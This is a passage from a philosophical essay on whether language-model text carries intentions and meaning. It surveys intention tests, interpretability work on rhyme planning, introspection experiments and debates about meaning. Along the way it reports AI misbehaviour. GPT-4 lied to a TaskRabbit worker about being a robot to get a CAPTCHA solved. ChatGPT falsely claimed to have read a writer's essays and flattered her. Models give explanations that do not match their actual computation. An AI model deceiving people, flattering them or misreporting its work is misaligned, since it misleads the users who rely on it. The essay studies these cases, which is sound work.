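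One definition of intention tests whether an agent intended to affect a result by holding that result fixed at what the action would produce, then checking whether an alternative action would be at least as good. For example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intends to affect whether Rufus dies. He would still plant it if Sibella were certain to die anyway, so her death is a side effect. If he wants both of them dead, guaranteeing one death may not stop him. The definition therefore uses the smallest set of results that, if guaranteed together, would remove his reason to act.

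Which effects count as intended can depend on which alternatives one considers. Suppose the surgeon who wants consent values her patient's knowing the survival rate at 5 and his consent at 3, and expects him to consent only if she says "survive". Saying "survive" is then worth 8 to her. Saying "10% die" would also inform him, so it would be worth 8 too if his consent were guaranteed. Compared with that wording, she intends only to affect whether he consents. Saying nothing would be worth 8 only if he were certain both to consent and to learn the rate from someone else, so compared with silence she intends both to inform him and to get his consent.

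Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, draws on criminal law instead. An agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

1. **Free agency:** it could have acted differently.
2. **Knowledge:** it can observe or infer the result.
3. **Foreseeable causality:** by its own estimate, the action can cause the result.
4. **Aim:** it wants the result, or it could have done something that it estimated was less likely to cause it.

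The second half of the last condition reflects how courts infer aims from conduct. Someone who knowingly fires a loaded gun at another person's head can hardly deny aiming to harm them. But it also covers much weaker cases. Suppose the surgeon with the fixed habit has read the research on framing. He can foresee that "survive" makes consent more likely, and he could have said "10% die" instead. By this condition, he directly intends the patient's consent, even though he has no view on what the patient should do. A chatbot that can explain the same research might also qualify, if its explanation counts as its own estimate.

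Ashton separately defines oblique intent, which covers side effects that the agent considers almost certain. For example, someone who has a rotten tooth pulled intends the pain obliquely. A label that sways only some patients would not meet that standard.

These definitions are hard to apply to language models because they refer to the agent's beliefs and preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that a language model's picture of the world is implicit, and researchers cannot simply look it up.

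### Testing intention through behaviour

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a definition that researchers can test without knowing the agent's preferences. An agent intended to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that another action would also cause it would make that action just as good. In terms of expected value, the condition is

value of the chosen action ≤ value of the alternative, with the outcome guaranteed

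Ward and colleagues, like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner before them, require the guaranteed outcomes to form the smallest set that works. They also require the smallest set of circumstances, so that an agent does not count as intending results that would have happened anyway. In their example, a video recommender earns reward when a user keeps watching, and earns more when he happens to fall asleep with the app running. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count a particular outcome as intended only if it is the best one possible, so on their definition the recommender intends only the watching that happens while the user is asleep, although it cannot make him fall asleep. On Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends the watching that it causes by showing him addictive videos.

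The behavioural version of the test fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with the original definition if the agent always makes the best choice in every altered situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change. Real systems meet these conditions only roughly. A machine as simple as a thermostat would also pass the test, because it stops heating a room that the sun has already warmed.

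The test can separate what an agent intends from what earned it rewards. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin in front of the program instead, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end. It had been rewarded for getting coins, but that was not why it went to the end. Another version, trained with coins in many places, did change course to get the coin.

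Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. A user said he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help.

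In another test, researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked about breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already suggested a banana, but kept hinting if he had suggested an apple. The apple control shows that the model was not just reacting to any mention of fruit.

A third case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it did not intend to teach him how to make an explosive. Alternatively, it may have known all along, and the new sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and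 being harmless. The sentence was supposed to change only whether the user already knew how to make C-4, but it also changed the text of the prompt, which can affect a language model's output.

The same difficulty would affect a test of the survival figure. To check whether the chatbot says "survive" to get consent, a researcher could ask the same question many times, adding in half the cases that the patient has already signed the consent form. If "survive" is just a habit learned from cheerful raters, its probability should stay about the same. If it falls from, say, 83% to 45%, consent may have been part of the reason for the wording. But doctors may also write more bluntly to patients who have already consented, and the model may be copying them. The researcher would also need to test prompts that guarantee consent in several other ways, and prompts that add irrelevant facts as controls.

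Some lawyers would accept a good result on tests like these as enough to attribute intent. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law has always used intent as a practical tool for assigning blame and managing risk, never as a simple report on someone's inner state. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start instead from the view that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. The two sides could agree on every test result and still disagree about intent. Looking inside a model can at least show whether it prepares for what it will write later, which would distinguish it from a simple device such as a thermostat.

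### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, writes rhyming couplets. They built a simplified stand-in for the model out of "features", patterns of activity that tend to occur with a recognisable idea, and traced how the features influenced one another. Because the tracing describes the stand-in, they treated the results as hypotheses and tested them by strengthening or weakening features in the real model. For example, when the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, the tracing suggested an intermediate step about Texas. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

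Researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, whereas a model that improvised would look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the choice of "like" earlier in the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote different words before the rhyme, to suit "habit".

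Altering these features worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. This is stronger evidence of planning than finding that a model's favoured answer is stable well before it appears, because changing the plan also changed the words leading up to the end of the line.

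The plan still falls short of an intention as Bratman describes it. Features for two possible endings were active at once, so the model may, like Jenny with her two targets, not have settled on either.

The model also followed inserted plans that didn't rhyme. One poem began with a line ending in "delight". After the researchers inserted "green" as the planned word, the model wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green", which leads naturally to "green" but doesn't rhyme. A poet who had chosen "green" for its rhyme would presumably drop it on noticing the mistake. This example doesn't show that the model never checks its planned rhymes, because the insertion may have been strong enough to override a check.

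The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their method may have missed some plans, or the model may sometimes write without one. They also studied just one model, which is now old.

Planning a rhyme doesn't require thinking about a reader. To find a comparable plan behind the survival figure, researchers would need to find features for something like "reassured patient" before the model writes "90", and show that suppressing them makes "10" more likely. Finding only features for "survive" would show that the model had planned the word, but not why.

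### A word the model disowned

A model's answer when asked whether it meant what it wrote is weak evidence by itself, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without drawing on whatever caused its words. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published in 2025) reports experiments designed to distinguish such explanations from those that do draw on the cause. Lindsey recorded the activity pattern associated with a known concept, added it to the activity of a Claude model, and checked whether the model's account of itself changed. Models sometimes detected the addition and named the concept correctly.

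Another experiment bears more directly on intention. An experimenter can write part of a model's reply and have the model continue as if it had written that part itself. Lindsey used this method to add an out-of-place word, such as "bread", to a model's reply. In its next reply, the model called the word an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before the word appeared. This time the model accepted the word as intentional. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this effect most strongly, and some other models to a lesser degree.

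The visible text was the same in both versions, so the model must have based its judgment on some trace of its earlier activity, not only on whether "bread" suited the context. When a patient asks a chatbot why it quoted the survival rate, its answer could therefore draw on such traces as well as on the visible text.

But the experimenter, not the model, wrote "bread" in both versions, and the inserted pattern led the model to claim the word as its own. The model's claim that it meant the word shows only that the word matched its earlier activity, not that this activity produced the word. This mistake makes a sincere-sounding "I meant to say that" poor evidence of an intention, but it does not prove that models lack intentions, because experimenters have also led people to claim choices they did not make.

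Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable and depends on context. Other researchers have mostly followed up the simpler test, in which a model has to notice an inserted concept:

- Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reproduced it in large open models. The models could often tell that something unusual had happened without knowing what. They tended to guess common, concrete concepts such as "apple", and needed fewer tokens to detect an insertion than to name it correctly.
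- Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report moderate detection rates and no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the model was playing the assistant role it had learned after pretraining.
- Giving a model accurate information about how such introspection works can also make a large difference. In one experiment, this raised detection from 0.3% to 39.2%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model was still poor at telling nine inserted concepts apart. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which concept it was, up from 0.62, whereas perfect answers would carry about 3.2 if the concepts were equally common.

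Lederman and Mahowald did not repeat the experiment with the disowned word, but their result matters for it. A model that detects a disturbance but has no access to its content could not tell whether it had been about to say "bread" or something else, so it could not use its earlier activity as evidence that it meant a particular word.

Developers can also train models to make these reports. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a small model (7 billion parameters) that learned to report concepts inserted into it. It correctly identified "volcano", a concept that had not been inserted during training. Such training could make models easier to inspect. It also means that a model may fail to report a plan only because it hasn't been trained to.

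### Knowing what the user wants

A speaker who wants to affect an audience needs some idea of what the audience knows or wants. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether models represent what a user is trying to do by sending a message. In the main experiment, users shared something they had made, such as a birdhouse. Some had first indicated that they were proud of it and wanted recognition, and others that they wanted blunt criticism, but the final message was identical.

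Kwon trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to distinguish the two cases using a model's internal activity just before it replied. To check that the probe had not just learned certain phrases, Kwon tested it on wordings absent from its training. The probe was right every time on all six open models, while a classifier that only counted words was right 48% of the time, about as good as guessing. When users only implied what they wanted, for example by mentioning that the object was a birthday present or would go into a portfolio, the probe was still right 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the word-counting classifier.

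Even so, some models often gave feedback to people who wanted recognition. Kwon then added an activity pattern related to wanting recognition and measured the replies again.

| Model | Respected the wish for recognition by default | After adding the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
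| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The gains are clear for the first three models. The others already respected the wish most of the time, and their small gains could be due to chance. Kwon concludes that these models usually register what the user wants, but some fail to act on it. Telling Qwen2.5-3B to consider what the user was looking for lowered its score from 65% to 45%, while an explicit instruction about what the user wanted raised the score to 93%.

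It is less certain that the added pattern represents the user's intention, because it also suppressed feedback that users had explicitly requested. The share of such requests that received feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in another, but only from 68% to 42% in the Llama model. The pattern therefore seems partly to control whether the models give feedback. Kwon argues against that reading because the pattern had little in common with the one that best predicted whether a reply would contain feedback.

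In another test, users described a difficulty and wanted either support or practical help. The probe distinguished these cases 71% to 86% of the time, but adding the corresponding pattern changed behaviour no more reliably than adding random ones. Kwon, an independent researcher, tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger systems behind popular chatbots.

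If they do apply, a chatbot that reads a patient's worried question may well represent that he wants reassurance. It might say "survive" because of that representation, or for the same reason it says "survive" to everyone. Researchers cannot tell which from a probe, since it shows only that the information is present. They would have to alter that information and see whether the wording changed.

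In Grice's terms, Kwon's models did something like the hearer's part and not the speaker's.

### What written reasoning shows

These indirect methods are still needed when a model writes out its reasoning, because its explanation can be wrong. The Anthropic researchers found a simple example when Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum, another determined that it had to end in 5, and the model combined the two. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens.

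The researchers suggest that models learn to explain by imitating explanations in their training data, and learn to add by a separate process. The model's explanation of how it added was therefore not necessarily a lie. A chatbot that explains why it said "survive" may likewise give the reason a doctor would.

The explanation of the sum came after the answer, so it could not have caused it. Reasoning that comes before an answer can be a cause, because it is part of the text the model continues. In their banana game, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and instructed it to write down its reasoning. It wrote that it needed "monkey" first, then hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. Once the user had said "monkey", it moved on to "banana". The reasoning matches the change in behaviour, so together they are better evidence of a goal than either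 would be alone. But the researchers had supplied the goal and explained how to reach it.

The Anthropic researchers warn that a model's written reasoning often misrepresents what happens inside it and may not be safe to rely on in medicine. One way to test a stated reason is to edit it. If a chatbot wrote that it would give the survival rate because the patient sounded frightened, a researcher could change this to say that the patient wants the bluntest figure, then let the model continue. If it still says "survive", the stated reason probably made little difference. If it switches to "10% die", the sentence can influence the wording. Even then, the model may originally have written the sentence to suit a wording it was already likely to choose, just as it wrote "like" to lead up to "rabbit".

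### The evidence and the checklist

Planning a word, having a goal, modelling a reader and intending the reader to recognise an intention are different abilities, relevant to different conditions for speaker meaning.

| Ability | State of the evidence | Condition it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a word | Strong for one model in some poems, where changing the plan changed the line | Commitment, in part |
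| Having a goal | Moderate, since GPT-4 changed its behaviour once a goal was met, but imitation or the altered text could explain some results | Effect, if the goal concerns the reader, and commitment |
| Modelling the reader | Strong that several open models represent what a user wants, but mixed on whether they use it | Needed for effect and recognition, but sufficient for neither |
| Intending recognition | None of these experiments tested it | Recognition, reason and openness |

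The evidence also comes from different models doing different things, and no single experiment shows a model planning a sentence because of what it will make a particular reader believe. It would be a guess to infer from the combined results that any one model can do this, though a model with all the separate abilities would be a more plausible candidate than one with none.

Ward and colleagues' test suggests a way to look for the missing intention. Suppose a model has to warn someone of a fault by writing in a log that is usually full of automatic messages. The reader will act only if he realises that the entry is a deliberate warning to him. A model that intends him to realise this should mark the entry as deliberate, perhaps by addressing him by name. If the model learns that he already knows any new entry will be a warning for him, it should make less effort to mark it.

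Passing this test would still be weak evidence, because people often address warnings to someone by name and a model could copy the habit. A stronger experiment would look for activity in the model that represents the reader recognising the entry as a warning, then suppress that activity without affecting the model's knowledge of the fault. If the model still reported the fault but no longer tried to make the warning recognisable, it would meet something close to Grice's second condition.

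## Whether model text has meaning without a speaker's intention

If the chatbot has no intention that it intends the patient to recognise, it doesn't meet Grice's conditions for speaker meaning. Its sentence about the operation might still be true or false, or it might only look like a statement, as ripples in sand can look like writing.

### Three claims that conflict

Stone and Stojnić describe the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

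1. Chatbot text is meaningful.
2. Chatbot text is meaningful only if the chatbot has communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

The first claim fits the way people criticise chatbots. In June 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It had not retrieved the essays, but it told her that it was reading every word and praised a line about Madonna that she had not written. Stone and Stojnić argue that we can call its statements false only if they mean something.

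The second claim comes from a long tradition in the philosophy of language. In "He noticed a weird racket in the closet", "racket" could be a noise or a piece of sports equipment. These are two words that sound alike but have separate histories, and the philosopher David Kaplan held that the speaker's intention determines which one the speaker has used. Others have also used the speaker's intention to explain what "that" and "there" refer to. The third claim rests partly on the design of reward models, which score texts rather than the propositions the texts convey.

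### Rejecting the first claim

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text has no contact with the things its words are about, and so cannot intend to refer to them. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages two people send each other, without seeing what they are discussing. In 2021, Bender and three colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" and argued that readers tend to look for a message in any fluent text, and so find one that the model did not put there.

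*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), an early reply, accepts that a language model has no will of its own and that the person who prompts it usually supplies the intent. But it objects to using intent as a test of understanding, because a simple scripted dialogue program might then count as understanding language better than a model that does nearly as well as people at reading comprehension.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend the sceptical conclusion without relying on the model's lack of contact with the world. Their premises are that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions.

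Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false, even though her listeners would naturally take "bat" to mean the sports equipment, which would make her sentence true. If so, what "bat" means here depends at least partly on her intention.

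Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," most readers would assume that Maya was wearing her own glasses. But if Sita has poor eyesight, the second sentence may explain how she managed to see Maya, and Maya may also have been wearing Sita's glasses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that only the speaker's intention can settle which reading is correct, so if a model with no intentions produced the sentences, there would be no fact about what they mean.

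The same reasoning applies to the patient's sentence. By McNeil's figures, "90% survive" is true if it means that 90% survive the treatment and false if it means that 90% are alive five years later. On this view, if the chatbot had no intention, the sentence has neither meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that every word, even one that seems unambiguous, needs a speaker's intention to have its conventional meaning. They reason that sounds and marks mean nothing in themselves and could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Conventions give them a meaning, but something has to connect a particular use of a word to one set of conventions. For example, "There is something in the boot" may be about a car if the speaker is using British English, but is about footwear if she is using Canadian English. She still cannot mean whatever she likes, since she has no reason to expect people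 in Toronto to think of a car.

This seems to ask a lot of ordinary speakers, few of whom could state the conventions they follow. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore require only implicit attitudes, which a speaker may be unable to put into words. Sita, for example, has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say "bat", that connection is her intention.

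They argue that models lack even this. Before a model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens and gives each token a number. "Bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat the writer meant. They see no way for a model to tell that its numbers stand for language, since the same type of model can process proteins or brain scans. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers the subway route and puts it into words. They say a model has learned only which tokens tend to go together.

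The point about "bat" applies only to the first step of the model's calculation. As Stone and Stojnić explain, the model then adjusts its representation of each word to fit the surrounding text. During pretraining, one use of "racket" helps to predict "serve" and "fault", and another "din" and "banging", so training pushes the model to represent the two uses differently. Stone and Stojnić cite strong evidence that trained models distinguish word senses. A model's internal activity could therefore determine which "bat" it has produced, though Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still deny that this activity is about animals.

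### Meaning that readers supply

If chatbot text has no meaning, it is surprising that people can learn from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like "A bat is stuck in the window". A reader named Sita might automatically read it as a sentence, but if pressed, she would agree that it has no meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what she supplies "ersatz meaning", because in effect she pretends that a competent English speaker wrote the words.

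On their account, people do the same with chatbots, and benefit from it. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers that a bat can. Reading "bat" as the animal makes the answer relevant and gives the reader a true belief. Reading it as sports equipment would be unhelpful, but strictly speaking it would not be a misunderstanding, because the answer had no meaning to understand.

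This account can make sense of Guinzburg's complaint, since ChatGPT's statements were false as any reader would interpret them. But it doesn't explain what connects chatbots' text with the facts. Chatbots often give correct directions, whereas nobody could learn the subway route by reading ant trails, however charitably.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have suggested that model text derives its meaning from the human writing used in training, much as a photocopy derives its meaning from the original. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopy has meaning because the copier preserves what the author wrote, and that models do not preserve meaning. They imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English, in the same patterns, but with very different meanings. A model trained on that community's writing would plausibly have the same parameters as one trained on ours,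 and produce the same text.

### Rejecting the second claim: words with a history

Many philosophers would accept that example but draw the opposite conclusion. According to externalists, what a word refers to depends on facts outside the mind of the person using it. The two models' words could refer to different things even if the models were identical inside, because each model learned its words from a different community.

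Grindrod's *Can language models like Chat GPT use words meaningfully* gives the example of the word "molybdenum". A person who doesn't know what distinguishes molybdenum from other metals can still use the word to talk about it, because they belong to a community that uses the word for that metal. A parrot that has learned the sound does not belong to that community. The question is whether a language model is more like the person or the parrot.

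Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words may well refer to things, as the person's do. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Her only belief about Peano is false, because Gödel proved it, but her statement is still about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the text a model learns from is made of words with a history of meaningful use, not bare shapes, and they think this history is enough to give the words reference.

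The externalist Saul Kripke held that a person who picks up a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. Somebody who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention must be very slight, perhaps just an unconscious intention to be part of a linguistic community. They know of no clear argument that models can or cannot have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that such a general intention could not determine whether a speaker who says "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment. Stone and Stojnić deny that the intention is necessary. In their view, the aardvark's owner has coined a new word with the same spelling, and people who go on using the old one need no special intention to keep its meaning.

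Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed a purely causal account in 2021. Roughly, a name used by a system refers to whatever was the main source of the information the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so if the main source of a model's information about the name is a famous boxer, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This objection assumes that the model has a single representation of the name. If context separates the different Muhammads, as it separates the two uses of "racket", each could have its own source. Steffen Koch also uses a causal theory to argue that models can refer with names and with words for kinds of things. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, finds that strategy needlessly controversial and proposes an alternative inspired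 by the philosopher J. L. Austin.

### Rejecting the second claim: saying what nobody meant

Stone and Stojnić argue from cases where people make mistakes. Dr X wants a nurse to give Mary her medication at 6pm. He looks at his watch, points at Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He does not know that Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, or that his watch stopped an hour ago, at 4pm. The nurse gives Jane the medication at 7pm and can fairly claim to have followed his instructions.

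In another example, Dr X writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but accidentally sends it to the nurse, who then tests a patient at four. Stone and Stojnić think it would be bizarre to insist that the nurse only imagined that the message meant something.

A defender of the second claim can answer that Dr X had intentions in both cases. He intended to refer to the person in the room he was pointing at, and he meant every word of the message to his child. The cases show that a sentence can mean something other than what its speaker had in mind, but they don't show that it can mean something with no intention behind it.

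Slips of the tongue are better evidence, because someone who says "tennis bat" when he wants the word "racket" has used the word "bat" without intending to. Stone and Stojnić explain this with psychologists' models of speech. In these models, thinking of a dog activates the stored word "dog" and also related words such as "cat" and "bone". The speaker says the most active word, which is occasionally the wrong one. On their view, this is the word the speaker has used, and it has its ordinary meaning because a chain of uses leads back to whoever coined it.

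A model also has stored representations of words, acquired from people's writing, that help determine what it produces. A wave that happens to trace "Spain" on a beach has no such representations. Stone and Stojnić can therefore say that the chatbot has produced an English word and the wave has not. They compare the chatbot to a chess program, which makes moves in the game without intending to follow the rules.

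Their account is closer to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's than it first appears. One pair calls the connection between Sita's concept and her word an implicit intention, and the other calls a similar connection the selection of a word. Both can say that her sentence was false because she used the word for the animal. They disagree about whether anything in a model can serve the same function. Slips favour Stone and Stojnić, because the speaker who said "tennis bat" was thinking of a racket, yet the word "bat" keeps its own meaning.

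Stone and Stojnić argue that linguistic rules, rather than intentions, determine what a pronoun refers to. Their example is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear this as a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", although they could easily work out that the speaker meant Thatcher. The two halves of the sentence are parallel, so the pronoun has to refer to Reagan, the object of the first half.

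"Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" has two possible structures. Liz poked Phil if the second half describes a result of the first, and Stanley if the halves are parallel. The sentences about the red glasses could work similarly, with the second explaining how Sita saw Maya or describing what she saw. But something has to determine which structure a chatbot's text has. Stone and Stojnić can point to the representation the model selected for a single word, but they identify nothing comparable for the link between two sentences.

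This gap matters less than Hattiangadi and Schoubye suppose. If nothing determines whom the text describes as wearing the glasses, the text is ambiguous, but it still means that somebody was wearing glasses and not that it was raining. The conversation will often determine the rest of the meaning. If the patient asked about his chances of dying during surgery, then "90% survive" is about surviving surgery.

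Grindrod suggests a compromise in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024). Communicative intentions may be one source of meaning, which people often rely on and models do not. A person's intention could then help determine what their "she" refers to, even if not every meaningful use of a word requires an intention.

### Rejecting the third claim

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever have since taken the bolder position that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that can believe, want and wonder about things. They think everyday descriptions of chatbots in these terms are reliable enough that philosophers should be slow to reject them. Stone and Stojnić object that their account does not explain what a communicative intention would be in a system like ChatGPT, or where Grice went wrong.

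People can also badly misjudge chatbots. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, participants tended to credit a secretly manipulative chatbot with good intentions.

Nuhu Osman Attah makes a more cautious case in *Do language models lack communicative intentions?* (2025). He argues that the usual denial that models have such intentions depends on strong Gricean assumptions about linguistic competence, and that evidence about people has made those assumptions untenable. Without them, he thinks, a fair comparison of how people and models work gives no good reason to think models lack communicative intentions.

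Young children are part of that evidence, since they communicate before they seem able to form the intentions Grice described. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, gives the example of a two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want". If Moore, in *Gricean communication, language development, and animal minds*, is right that communicative intentions are less demanding than many people suppose, infants can have them. But evidence about children cannot show that a model has them too. Attah's argument, if it succeeds, removes a reason to deny that models have intentions without giving a reason to think they do.

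Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner offer a possible positive example in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). During safety tests, GPT-4 asked a freelance worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. When prompted to write out its reasoning, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told him it had a vision impairment.

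Millière and Buckner think this exchange shows, at most, something analogous to a communicative intention. GPT-4 seemed to aim to make the worker believe something, which fits the first of Grice's three clauses. But people had set the overall goal, and GPT-4's written reasoning may not have caused the lie. The exchange also shows no sign of the other two intentions, which concern how the worker would come to believe it.

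### Two notions of representation

Leighton grants that models have no communicative intentions but denies that text needs them to play a part in conversation. Leighton attributes much of the remaining disagreement to different notions of representation. The distinction comes from the philosopher Huw Price. A fuel gauge represents by tracking the world, since its needle moves with the level of fuel. A statement also represents through its place in reasoning. "The cat is on the mat" implies that something is on the mat, and it conflicts with "The cat is outside".

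Leighton argues that chatbot text clearly represents in the second sense. People can draw conclusions from it, challenge it and get a correction. If a user asks what Paris is known for and then explains that she meant Paris, Texas, the chatbot changes its answer.

Whether the text is also about the world depends on what one thinks that requires. Followers of Grice require intentions, and others require causal links. Leighton's minimal requirement is that people are entitled to treat the text as being about the world, not just that they do. Others must be able to challenge it, and facts must be able to defeat it, as when a train that should have arrived at three has not appeared by quarter past.

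Hattiangadi and Schoubye would dispute even the claim about reasoning. Piantadosi and Hill argued in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that meaning lies largely in the relations between concepts, and that models capture some of these relations. The word "and" seems a good candidate for this kind of meaning, because its meaning is closely tied to the inferences people make with it. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that an electronic circuit can have the same structure if its output is on only when both inputs are on. The circuit does not express "and" unless its inputs already stand for statements.

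Leighton could answer that people routinely challenge and correct chatbot text but never a circuit's statements. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that this is still ersatz meaning, since people are the ones who keep the practice going. Here the two sides agree about how people use the text but disagree about whether the meaning belongs to the text itself. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes about language models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, and more data about chatbots may not resolve this one.

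### Slanted text that nobody meant to slant

"90% survive" and "10% die" are two frames for one fact only if both state that fact, and they do so because of what the English words mean. If Stone and Stojnić are right, the chatbot's sentence has that meaning whatever the chatbot intended, if anything. We then don't need to decide whether anyone wanted the patient to feel reassured before saying that the answer gave a true figure, left out the five-year figure and used the more reassuring label.

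People already produce slanted sentences without meaning to, as a teacher might by announcing that girls do just as well as boys at maths.

On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, the chatbot's text presents no facts, so the slant can exist only in readers' interpretation. Studies of framing would produce the same results, because researchers and patients both read the text as English. But their view makes it harder to explain what is wrong with the answer. A patient who took "90% survive" to describe his chances over five years would not have misunderstood it, and a hospital could not strictly call it misleading, only say that patients tend to mislead themselves with it. This favors the view that the words have their ordinary meaning, but does not prove it.

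Whether the word "survive" is a sign that the rate is better than expected depends on how closely the model's wording varies with the facts. The word's conventional meaning is not enough to settle this on its own.

Stone and Stojnić also warn that making chatbots say only true things would not be enough. ChatGPT told Guinzburg that her selection of essays was already "a fantastic spread" and offered to write a letter she had not asked for. They would object to flattery like this even if the praise were true, because it encourages people to overestimate the chatbot and use it compulsively.

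## Whose intentions and responsibility stand behind model text

Even if the chatbot intended nothing by "90% survive", a person may have slanted the answer through it, as a hospital committee speaks through its leaflet. The sociologist Erving Goffman divided the speaker into three roles, which help compare those who might be responsible for the answer. The animator produces the sounds or marks, the author chooses the thoughts and words, and the principal is the person or body whose position the words state.

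The surgeon who wants consent is the animator, the author and the principal. For the leaflet, the printer is the animator, the committee is the author and the hospital is the principal. For the chatbot, a program is clearly the animator, but it is unclear who, if anyone, is the author or the principal.

### Meaning that comes from a design

Philosophers usually explain the meaning of older automatic text as derived intentionality. John Searle, whom Stone and Stojnić quote, wrote that "our tools are extensions of our purposes", which is why we naturally talk as if tools had purposes too. According to John Haugeland, people interpret an automatic system that works with symbols by looking for a way to assign meanings to its outputs so that they consistently make sense, given the system's inputs and other outputs.

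A weather program that turns simulation results into a written forecast is easy to interpret this way. Suppose it has a rule to mention wind only above 40 kilometres an hour. If the wind is 30, the forecast leaves it out because an engineer decided that readers could do without it. The engineer made that selection in advance, without seeing this forecast.

In a form letter from a bank, "you" refers to the customer who receives it, although the system's designers have never heard of most customers. Stone and Stojnić point out that this puzzle also arises without machines, since a roadside billboard saying "Jesus loves you" addresses strangers too. An intention can therefore cover cases that nobody considered individually. This makes it easier to extend the account to chatbots, whose developers cannot foresee each conversation either.

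### Machines as proxies

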